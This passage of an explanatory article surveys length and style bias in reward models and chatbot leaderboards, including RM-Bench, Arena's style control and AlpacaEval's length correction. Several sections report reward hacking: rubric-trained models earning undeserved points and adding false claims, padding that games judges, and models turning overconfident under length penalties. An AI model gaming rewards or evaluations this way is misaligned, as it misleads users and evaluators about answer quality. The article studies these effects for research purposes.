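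Training a language model on these scores exaggerates the preference, as it does with any split vote. If a reward model learned from WebGPT only that longer answers win 55.7% of the time, training with a drift penalty of 0.1 could raise the share of long answers from 50% to 91%.

Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. LLM judges preferred the resulting models to the untrained ones 56% to 64% of the time, compared with 58% to 63% for models trained with a real reward model. The judges may have favoured length, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the untrained model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the model trained on length. The researchers suggest that the drift penalty discouraged repetition,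 so the trained model lengthened its answers by making them more descriptive.

### Tests that set style against correctness

The simplest test for length bias is to add words to an answer without adding content and see whether its score rises. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues did this in *One Bias After Another* (2026) with school maths problems, where correctness is easy to check. For each problem they had a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

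An older reward model based on DeBERTa usually picked the correct answer when that answer was padded, but did no better than chance when it was concise. Without the concise version, the model would have seemed good at maths. Anyone repeating the test should check the padded answers for new mistakes, since a rewrite nearly three times as long could introduce several.

*RM-Bench* (2024) tests formatting as well as length. It has about 1,330 prompts, covering chat, code, maths and safety. As *AdaJudge* (2026) explains, each prompt comes with a better and a worse response, and each response exists in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting, such as headings and lists. Pairing every version of the better response with every version of the worse one gives nine comparisons:

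- **Easy:** in three, the better response has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal:** in three, the styles match.
- **Hard:** in three, the better response has the plainer style.

A hard pair about the sky might set the one-sentence reply A against a page with headings that wrongly attributes the colour to reflections from the sea. Even the best of the nearly 40 reward models in the original study struggled to beat chance when style favoured the wrong answer. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note that the top-ranked model scored 89.0% on easy pairs, 74.7% on normal ones and 46.6% on hard ones. Its average of 70.1% hid the low score on hard pairs.

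A high score on hard pairs can also mislead, because a model that always picked the plainer response would get all of them right and every easy pair wrong. A model that ignored style would score about the same on all three splits, so a developer should look for a smaller gap between easy and hard pairs without a drop in accuracy on normal pairs.

### Changing the training data

If reward models learn to favour length because long responses win too often in the data, the obvious remedy is to make longer and shorter responses win equally often. Singhal and colleagues grouped pairs by their difference in length and discarded the surplus, so that, for example, the winner was 20 tokens longer in as many pairs as it was 20 tokens shorter.

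Balancing the data so that long and short responses won equally often worked well on Stack. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and the resulting language model wrote answers of 148 tokens that beat the ordinary model's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so balancing does not guarantee that a model will ignore length.

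Adding pairs harmed accuracy less than removing them. In the added pairs, the researchers labelled a response to the prompt as better than a response written for a different prompt, a distinction that length doesn't help to make. On WebGPT, this cut the correlation with length from 0.72 to 0.35 and raised accuracy by a point. The resulting language model wrote answers of 139 tokens instead of 230, and LLM judges rated the shorter and longer answers about equally.

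A developer can also keep every pair and count some more than others. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, do this in three steps:

1. They train a reward model and estimate how a little more weight on each training pair would change its errors on RM-Bench's easy, normal and hard splits.
2. They calculate a set of weights that should improve the hard split and worsen the easy one.
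3. They train a new reward model on the weighted pairs.

With Google's Gemma 2 9B as the base, accuracy rose by 14.2 percentage points on hard pairs and fell by 14.0 on easy ones. The same weights also worked for smaller and larger Gemma 2 models. The method assumes that the existing data contains enough pairs to teach the model the right preference and that the chosen benchmark measures the fault that needs correcting. The method targets RM-Bench's own splits, so RewardBench 2 is a more independent check, and accuracy there fell by 1.4 points.

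Reweighting also made the model much worse on safety questions that a chatbot should answer, which the researchers traced to a small class of training pairs. A version with separate targets for each subject gained less on hard pairs (10.2 points) and lost less on easy ones (5.6 points), but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

### What a length penalty does to a good long answer

A length penalty needs no retraining because it subtracts points from the finished score. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) tested a penalty of 0.001 points per character.

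Suppose a physics student asks why the sky is blue. Reply A has 159 characters, and the full explanation C has 816. A third reply restates A's content in different words to reach the same length as C. The reward model gives each long reply 0.4 points for length alone, and C's additional facts are worth 0.2 points to the student.

| Reply | Value of the content | Length bonus | Original score | Penalty | New score |
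|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| A with padding | 1.00 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| C | 1.20 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The penalty correctly moves the padded reply below A, but it also moves down C, which deserved to beat A. The two long replies lose 0.66 points more than A, which is 0.26 more than their bonus, so a reply of that length now needs at least 0.26 points' worth of new facts to beat A.

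A penalty of 0.0006 per character would roughly cancel the bonus. A and its padded version would then score the same, and C would win by 0.2. The developer needs the padded reply to find this figure. Comparing only A and C would suggest a penalty of about 0.0009, because C scores 0.6 points higher and is 657 characters longer. That penalty would remove the value of C's facts along with the bonus and leave the two replies tied.

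Regression calibration has this weakness on a larger scale. It fits a smooth curve to the average score at each length across many responses, then subtracts the curve's value from each response's score. The curve can bend, so the bonus for each additional character can vary with length. The method still assumes that good answers aren't longer, on average, than bad ones.

### Separating length from quality inside the model

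Other methods try to isolate the part of a reward model that responds to length. ODIN, a 2024 method that Lamparth and colleagues review, gives the reward model two outputs. Training pushes one output to follow length and the other to be unrelated to it, and the developer then discards the one that follows length. Like regression calibration, ODIN assumes that nothing about length is worth keeping.

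A later method, ALBM, keeps the length output and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt. In tests on WebGPT judged by an LLM, answers from the ALBM-trained model beat ordinary ones in 37% of comparisons and lost in 28%, while ODIN's won 28% and lost 31%. Both methods shortened answers, so ALBM's advantage may come from allowing longer answers to questions that need them.

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model after training. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers before scoring it. The researchers average these lists separately for padded correct answers and concise correct answers, and use the difference between the two averages as the direction for length. They then remove the part of each list along this direction and score what remains. This assumes that the model represents length separately from anything useful.

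The assumption seems reasonable for length. The correction narrowed the gap between padded and concise maths answers, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. The correction failed for flattery because it couldn't stop reward models from agreeing with users' wrong answers without also making them reject some right ones.

Shinoda and colleagues' method, CIRM, finds neurons in a reward model whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt. When the model scores a response, CIRM sets the activity of these neurons, fewer than 2% of the total, to their median values. The table compares CIRM on the reward model FsfairX with the two ways of subtracting a length term. It also includes the reweighted Gemma models.

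| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Regression calibration | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| CIRM | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Reweighted, three targets | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |
| Reweighted, separate targets by subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% |

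Some loss on easy pairs is acceptable, because the uncorrected models got many of them right through style alone. But regression calibration overcorrects. The uncorrected model did 39 points better on easy pairs than on hard ones, while the corrected model did 20 points better on hard pairs. It favoured plain, short responses about half as strongly as the uncorrected model favoured elaborate ones. CIRM had almost no effect here, and it raised a second reward model's score on hard pairs by only 1.9 points.

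Shinoda and colleagues then used the corrected scores to train chatbots. CIRM raised the win rate in three of four set-ups but hardly changed answer length. In one set-up, the length penalty cut the average answer from 2,193 characters to 1,571. The unadjusted win rate fell from 47.5% to 40.2%, but the length-adjusted win rate rose from 37.5% to 44.5%, so whether the penalty helped depends on whether a fair comparison should adjust for length.

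All these methods need a list of unwanted features. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) also starts from a list, but selects the features that most affect scores in each new dataset. It changes only the last step of the reward model, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score. Across five reward models, average accuracy on hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On Arena votes where style conflicted with the voters' choice, one model's accuracy rose from 20.3% to 56.1%. Because this test includes only such conflicts, it can't show whether the corrected model has started to prefer plain answers for their own sake.

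### When the correction goes too far

Fein and colleagues found this reversed preference in several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias towards long answers. These models picked the correct maths answer less often when it was padded, sometimes scoring a concise wrong answer above it. Readers could reasonably object to 477 words on a school maths problem, but few would rather have a wrong answer.

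A correction can also look successful because the developer measures it across the wrong set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues applied regression calibration to five reward models. Across answers to all prompts, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But when developers use a reward model to train a language model or pick its best answer, they compare answers to the same prompt. In those comparisons, the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and three models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On maths problems, one reward model's accuracy in picking the best of 64 answers fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

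Some questions need longer answers than others. If answers to hard questions tend to be both long and highly scored, a curve of score against length fitted across all questions will include part of that difference in its estimate of length bias. Subtracting the curve then penalises longer answers to every question, including questions where length never raised the score.

### When another cue takes over

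Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one cue can push a language model towards others, which they call reward bias substitution. They trained a small Llama model with one of the newer reward models, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and repeated each run four times.

| Penalty per 100 tokens | 0 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
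| Correct answers to trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence the model stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Correct multiple-choice answers | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged. But the model got more trivia questions wrong and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. Training without the penalty caused neither the extra errors nor the higher confidence.

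The researchers' explanation is that expressing doubt takes words, and reward models give it lower scores anyway. There is good evidence for the second part. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before correct answers, reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. A language model trained to be brief could therefore score higher on both counts by dropping its hedges.

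The experiment doesn't fully establish this, though it shows more clearly that the penalty did harm. Stated confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so overconfidence grew mostly because the model was wrong more often, which dropping hedges wouldn't directly cause. The accuracy figure for the largest penalty is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 29% to 52%. Lamparth and colleagues tested one language model, one reward model and one set of training prompts, and did not measure whether confidence affected rewards more after the penalty.

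They also prove that tests on a fixed set of responses can't rule out substitution. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and identical test results, but different starting language models. After training, the correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, moves the bias elsewhere in the third and overcorrects in the fourth. A reward model's RM-Bench score therefore can't show how training with it will change a chatbot.

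Of 30 published works on correcting bias in reward models, none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it to another feature. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using the corrected reward model to train at least two different language models, or to choose among their answers, and then checking the answers for correctness, length, confidence and flattery.

### Why rubrics can lengthen answers

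Replacing the reward model with a rubric doesn't avoid the problem, because most rubric items reward an answer for containing something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) classified almost 13,000 items from medical and science rubrics. Items that reward facts, disclaimers or formatting carried 90.2% of the weight, while items that check whether claims are true or penalise unwanted content carried 8.6%.

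A language model trained on such rubrics wrote much longer answers with more factual claims, including more false ones. The share of content-requiring items it met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other items it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Three leading LLM judges compared answers to medical questions from before and after training. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without it.

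| Quality, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

These results come from a run in which a fairly accurate judge marked the rubric. With a weaker judge, the model also learned to earn points it didn't deserve, for example by meeting only half of a two-part item. During training on medical questions, the share of newly awarded points that all three leading judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The better judge roughly halved the loss in overall quality on medical questions but could not prevent it, because the rubric still gave points for additions. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic marking in training, also concludes that a better judge does not fix a badly specified rubric.

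Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a model on a rebalanced rubric, so the evidence that the balance of items caused the longer answers is only correlational. They also ran each set-up only once. Still, adding items that penalize false, irrelevant or repeated material is a sensible precaution. For example, if the reader of the sky question asked only about daytime, a rubric that gives a point for mentioning sunsets also needs an item that penalizes irrelevant material.

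### Deciding whether length is a bias

Some of the link between length and reward is legitimate. In work that Lamparth and colleagues review, reward rose with length when the added text contained information, and the relationship flattened beyond roughly 100 tokens. On prompts where raters favoured the longer response, balancing the data more than doubled the reward model's error rate, as did using ODIN. People also differ in how much detail they want, so a single correction will suit some readers better than others.

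Fein and colleagues set a modest standard: wordiness alone should never make a reward model prefer a wrong answer to a right one. That doesn't settle which of two correct answers should win, and votes can't settle it either. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove this for any feature that a developer might want to remove. Their method builds on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The developer declares a feature in advance, such as being at least 1.5 times as long as the other response. Each rater *k* then has a bias θ_k towards it. When response 1 has the feature and response 2 does not:

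P(rater *k* chooses 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂ + θ_k)))

Suppose 69% of votes go to the long response, which corresponds to a lead of 0.8 points. The long response may be 0.8 points better, with no bias among raters. It may also be 0.3 points better, with every rater adding 0.5 for length, or 0.2 points worse, with every rater adding 1. All three explanations predict the same votes, so collecting more votes won't help us choose between them. We can use the votes to tell whether one rater likes length more than another, but not whether a taste they all share is a mistake.

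The developer therefore has to choose how much of the shared taste the language model should learn. By default, BA-DPO keeps the feature about as common as it was before training. On MultiPref, this default removed about half of the lengthening that ordinary DPO caused, with no loss in judged quality. Training multiplies the effect of this choice. With a drift penalty of 0.1, treating half a point as quality instead of bias makes the odds of a long answer about 150 times higher.

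To inform that choice, the developer could gather evidence from outside the votes by showing people pairs drawn from reply A, its padded version and C. If people choose C over A but A over the padded version, they want C's facts. If they prefer A to the padded version but the reward model doesn't score A higher, the error is in the reward model. If people also choose the padded version over A, they may be taking length as a sign of effort or finding the repetition helpful.

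To test whether padding makes a reply more useful, the developer could give each person either the padded or the shorter reply, then ask them to explain why the sky is blue and record how long they took. Padding that improves their explanations is worth keeping, but if it only takes up their time, the developer has good grounds for treating votes for it as a bias. The result applies only to the kind of question tested, since repetition that wastes a reader's time in an answer about the sky may help someone following instructions for taking a medicine.

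## Ranking models when style sways the votes

A model may rank highly on a public leaderboard partly because it writes long, tidy answers. Leaderboards rely on votes that visitors have already cast, so several estimate how much style contributed to each model's score and subtract it. Developers who train models on readers' votes can test beforehand whether padding helps those readers.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

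The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It went by the name Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes, which it turns into rankings in four steps:

1. Visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers, and the site then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already knew the names don't count.
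2. Arena discards some votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a limit on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of votes. Other filters remove conversations in which someone asks a model to identify itself, and votes from people who seem to choose arbitrarily.
3. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry formula to the remaining votes, which gives each model a score. Rare match-ups get more weight, to make up for differences in how often models appear.
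4. It publishes each score with a margin of error, a rank and a "rank spread", which is the range of ranks the model could plausibly have.

Arena calculates the best rank in a model's spread by assuming that the model's true score is at the top of its margin and every other model's is at the bottom. For the worst rank, it assumes the reverse. In late October 2026, two models on Arena's ranking without style control both scored 1501. The one with about 83,000 votes had a spread from 4th to 10th place, and the one with about 6,000 from 3rd to 14th. The leader was 10 points ahead of the second-place model, so voters would be expected to prefer it only about 51% of the time.

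### Adding style to the formula

Style control changes the third step. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, introduced it in August 2024. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* sets out the method:

1. Count the tokens, headers, lists and bold passages in each answer.
2. For each feature, take the difference between the two answers' counts and divide it by their sum. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens then differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, although the gap is 20 tokens in both cases.
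3. Standardise these differences, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation for any feature. This makes the effects of length and lists comparable.
4. Fit the Bradley–Terry formula again with the differences as extra terms.

The new formula is:

P(model 1 wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₁ − β₂ + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)))

Here β₁ and β₂ are the two models' scores, and z₁ to z₄ are the differences in style. The coefficients γ₁ to γ₄ measure how much each feature sways the vote, and they are the same for all models. If two answers match in style, every *z* is 0 and only the models' scores matter. An adjusted score therefore estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long and as heavily formatted as its opponents'.

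Suppose model 1 beats model 2 in 60% of battles, and its answers are one standard unit longer. The terms in the formula must then add up to 0.41. If the length coefficient is 0.25, the remaining 0.16 is model 1's lead apart from length, so it would win 54% of battles at equal length.

The regression can separate a model's score from the effect of its style only because the same model writes answers of different lengths. If model 1 wins mainly when its answer is longer, the regression gives more weight to length. If it wins just as often with shorter answers, the regression gives the model itself a higher score. But if its answers were always longer than model 2's by the same proportion, votes between those two models couldn't show whether voters preferred the length or the content of model 1's answers.

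### Which models moved in 2024

The table shows how some ranks changed when LMSYS controlled for all four features. Ranks include ties, so several models could share sixth place.

| Model | All prompts | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Grok-2 | 2 → 5 | 2 → 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
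| Grok-2 mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

The latest version of ChatGPT stayed first on both lists. The small models GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell furthest, which suggests that much of their appeal came from presentation. LMSYS wrote that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its overall rank did not change.

Length had by far the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Long answers probably contain more lists, so part of the effect of length showed up as an effect of lists. Any other quality that the regression leaves out could distort the coefficients in the same way.

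Length has a large coefficient, but it doesn't explain every model's change in rank. Claude 3 Opus rose only two places when LMSYS controlled for length alone, but eight when it controlled for formatting alone. Grok-2 mini fell nine places in either case.

### Emoji and tone

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added each answer's emoji count and tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the tone on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive.

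| Length and formatting | Coefficient | Tone | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.2381 | Very positive | 0.0285 |
| Headers | 0.0290 | Positive | 0.0146 |
| Lists | 0.0201 | Neutral | −0.0258 |
| Bold text | 0.0135 | Negative | −0.0428 |
| Emoji | −0.0039 | Very negative | −0.0034 |

With these controls, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while Claude 3.7 rose. Emoji had almost no effect once the regression accounted for the other features. Arena voters like an expressive tone, as Movva and colleagues also found, but adding emoji to an otherwise flat answer probably wouldn't win many votes.

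In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them. These win rates are not adjusted for length or model strength. If the best models are also cheerful, the figures exaggerate the effect of cheerfulness.

Length has a larger effect. Between two equally strong models, a standardised length difference of 1 gives the longer answer odds of e^0.2381, or 1.27 to 1, a 56% chance of winning. The sky replies A and C, with 22 and 142 words, have a length difference of 0.73 before standardising. If the standard deviation were 0.3, that would be 2.4 units, and C would have a 64% chance of winning on length alone.

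The length coefficient equals about 41 points on Arena's leaderboard. On the chess scale that Arena imitates, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A lead of 1 in the formula above means odds of about 2.7 to 1, so one unit equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 points. Arena describes its published scores as coefficients multiplied by 400, plus 1000, which would make the length coefficient equal to 95 points, but multiplying by 400 is correct only when the coefficients are exponents of 10, and the formula above uses exponents of e.

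In the October 2026 ranking without style control, about 41 points separated first place from fifteenth. The effect of length may have changed since April 2025, but a 41-point effect would matter a great deal among the leading models.

### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

A company can also tune a model to voters' tastes before submitting it. In April 2025, users questioned the ranking of Meta's newly released Llama 4 Maverick. The version on the leaderboard was called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental". In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Arena said that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers".

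Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles so that people could judge the answers themselves. It also added the version Meta had released for download and revised its policies. In its statement, Arena treated the dispute as a matter of disclosure and didn't accuse Meta of manipulating votes.

Style control only partly helps here. The experimental version fell when Chen and colleagues controlled for style and tone, but the adjusted score still applied to a different model from the downloadable one. A reader choosing a model needs votes on the version they can use.

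*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) argues that the problem was broader. It describes undisclosed private testing on Arena, selective reporting of scores, and unequal access to Arena's data, which helped some companies overfit their models to the leaderboard.

Selective reporting can raise a score even if no version is better than the others. Suppose a company tests ten equally good versions, and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest score will be about 6 points too high on average. New votes after the release would correct this. Since September 2025, if Arena first tested a model anonymously, it has marked the model's score as "preliminary" until enough of these votes arrive.

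### Votes during real conversations

SEAL Showdown, a leaderboard from the data company Scale AI, collects votes while people are using a chatbot. The site occasionally offers users two answers to their latest message, one from the model they are using and one from another model. Users can decline before seeing either. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a regression that controls for length, Markdown formatting and the time each answer took to load. The regression also includes a term for any advantage the current model has from already being in the conversation.

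Loading time matters because people can see which answer is slower, and slower answers did better. Scale AI suggests that users may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought. The table shows how each control changed the ranks of some of the 13 models.

| Model | No control | Loading time | Length | Formatting | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
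| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 2 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 8 |
| o3 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

The two Gemini models wrote the longest answers and dropped the most places in the ranking when Scale AI controlled for length. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter.

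The thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1, which reasons at length before it answers, fell five places when Scale AI controlled only for loading time. Part of that drop may be unfair, because Claude's thinking versions did better than the ordinary ones on difficult prompts. Voters who chose a slow answer may have done so because the extra reasoning had improved it. Scale AI acknowledges that unmeasured factors could explain the effect of loading time.

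OpenAI's o3 rose four places when Scale AI controlled only for formatting. The model often answered without Markdown, and Scale AI didn't instruct it to use any. Its lower rank before the adjustment may therefore reflect the test's set-up more than the model itself, since a one-line instruction might have fixed the formatting.

About 60% of participants cast three votes or fewer, so the ranking doesn't depend on a small group of enthusiasts. But most participants had a college degree, so it may not represent people with less education.

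### Correcting an LLM judge's win rates

AlpacaEval is a benchmark that uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. A model answers 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with one of its own. The model's score is its win rate, and GPT-4 Turbo's is 50% by definition. The benchmark's designers originally did not correct for the judge's length bias because people had shown a similar one. They later found that models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that would probably not work on people.

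Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a regression with three terms: the model's strength, the difference in length, and the instruction's difficulty for GPT-4 Turbo. They then set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result estimates how often the judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. Each model has its own length coefficient, whereas Arena uses one for all models.

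To test the correction, the researchers asked several models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows each win rate before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | Ordinary | Ordinary, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
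| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |

One sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate by more than 40 percentage points. The correction reduced this range to about 10 points for GPT-4 Turbo and almost eliminated it for Mixtral. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by writing longer answers, perhaps because its detailed answers were actually better.

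The correction also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although the evidence for an improvement was fairly weak (*p* = 0.07). Arena had not yet introduced style control, so its ranking still reflected people's preference for long answers. If removing the judge's preference for length improved the match, that preference was probably stronger than people's.

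A simple length correction can be easy to exploit. Dubois and colleagues cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, but kept the strong ones that were about as long as GPT-4 Turbo's. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, as expected for mostly useless answers. A plain regression attributed the losses to length, so removing the length term raised the win rate to 25.9%. The researchers therefore added a penalty on large length effects, which lowered the win rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

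### Information and desirability

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue that judges reward the information in long answers rather than length itself. They divide an answer's quality into two parts. **Desirability** covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and politeness. **Information mass** is the amount of information in the answer, measured by conditional entropy, a statistical estimate of how much the answer adds to the prompt.

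The researchers first changed desirability while keeping information mass about the same, using GPT-4 Turbo as both the writer and the judge. An answer repeated three times was much longer but contained no new information, and it won less than half of its comparisons with the original. Answers that were biased, illogical, offensive or full of irrelevant detail also lost more often than they won, while logical ones did better than the original. When the researchers then changed the amount of information, detailed answers did best and concise ones worst.

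The judge therefore doesn't reward every kind of added length, and crude padding is a poor way to win. But prompting the models for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate from 50% to 70% and GPT-3.5's from 15% to 30%. The underlying models were unchanged, so differences in benchmark scores can come from the prompts rather than the models.

Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length. GPT-4 Turbo writes five reference answers to each instruction, one in each 200-word range up to 1,000 words. The judge then compares a model's answer with the reference in the same range. To test this method, the researchers asked people to judge three kinds of GPT-4 Turbo answer.

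| Prompt | People, ordinary reference | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | AdapAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

Length control estimates what win rates would be if answers were equally long, so it is better judged against people's choices when the reference is matched for length. By that standard, length control was off by 6, 2 and 10 percentage points, and AdapAlpaca by about 1. Hu and colleagues unfairly compare length control with people's choices against the ordinary reference, and conclude from differences of 7 to 24 points that it is unreliable. The 10-point error still supports part of their criticism, because the correction removed credit for answers that people preferred even when length was similar.

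Matching lengths also helps show whether training has improved a model or only made its answers longer. Direct preference optimisation raised the win rate of TÜLU 2 70B, an open model, by 8.3 points on AlpacaEval and 7.0 points on AdapAlpaca, so most of the gain remained when the judge compared answers of similar length. AdapAlpaca also has a weakness, because asking a model to explain something simple in 900 words may produce a poor reference answer that is easy to beat.

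### When style is part of a good answer

Numbered steps help someone following a recipe, and an extra paragraph may contain a fact the reader needs. Style control removes the average effect of such features and, like a length penalty on a reward model, doesn't distinguish a useful paragraph from padding.

Suppose three models are equally accurate. The first writes short answers. The other two write answers one standard unit longer, but one adds facts voters want and the other repeats itself. The length coefficient is 41 points.

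| Model | Lead over the short model | Lead after style control |
|---|---|---|
| Longer, with useful facts | +70 | +29 |
| Longer, with padding | +15 | −26 |

Style control moves the padded model below the short one, even though voters slightly preferred the padded model. It also removes more than half of the lead that the informative model had earned. The gap between the two longer models stays at 55 points, so style control is more reliable for comparing models with similar styles than for comparing a brief model with a thorough one.

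From the start, LMSYS described its analysis as observational and warned that length may correlate with quality for reasons the regression doesn't capture. For example, an answer to a reasoning question may be both longer and better because the model works through the problem step by step. Chen and colleagues give the same warning about positive tone. LMSYS hoped to run randomised trials, which could show whether changing an answer's length or formatting changes people's votes.

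The best approach is to publish rankings both with and without style control, as Arena does. The ranking without style control is more useful to someone who won't specify a format, because they will read answers in the model's usual length and layout. The style-controlled ranking is more useful to a developer who will specify one. For example, a developer who plans to limit every answer to 100 words has little reason to care how well a model writes headings. However, the style-controlled score doesn't measure how well the model follows that limit.

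### What Arena measures in 2026

Style control appears to be the default for Arena's text ranking. When Arena added search models in August 2025, it found that style affected votes differently for search and made the ordinary formula the default for the search ranking.

Arena has since adjusted for other biases the same way it adjusted for length. In March 2026, it began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies. Arena added a term for each bias to the regression.

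In July 2026, Arena introduced a factuality ranking, which users have to switch on. Software divides each answer into claims, and AI agents search the web to estimate the probability that each claim is true. The answer with the higher average probability wins the factuality comparison. Arena then fits one set of scores to both the votes and the factuality results, giving factuality a weight of 25%.

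Arena checked more than 2 million claims and found that 87% of those in text battles were true. Most of the highest-ranked models lost points as factuality counted for more in the ranking. OpenAI's and SpaceXAI's models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's and Google's generally fell or stayed level, and some from Meta and Baidu dropped sharply. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual, so votes are a poor substitute for checking facts.

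Arena presents factuality as a more direct answer to the worry behind style control. It writes that "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", but that good presentation can hide mistakes. Factuality scores, however, are biased towards answers that make fewer claims. Because the score is an average over claims, an answer with one true claim beats an answer with nineteen true claims and one false one. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) acknowledges that a model could avoid every error by making no claims at all, which is one reason why votes keep most of the weight.

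Arena also introduced three other measures in 2026, which Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026) and the leaderboard changelog describe:

- Agent Arena, from June, ranks models on longer tasks by how people and software respond. It looks at whether users download the files, express disapproval or have to repeat a correction, and at how often commands fail.
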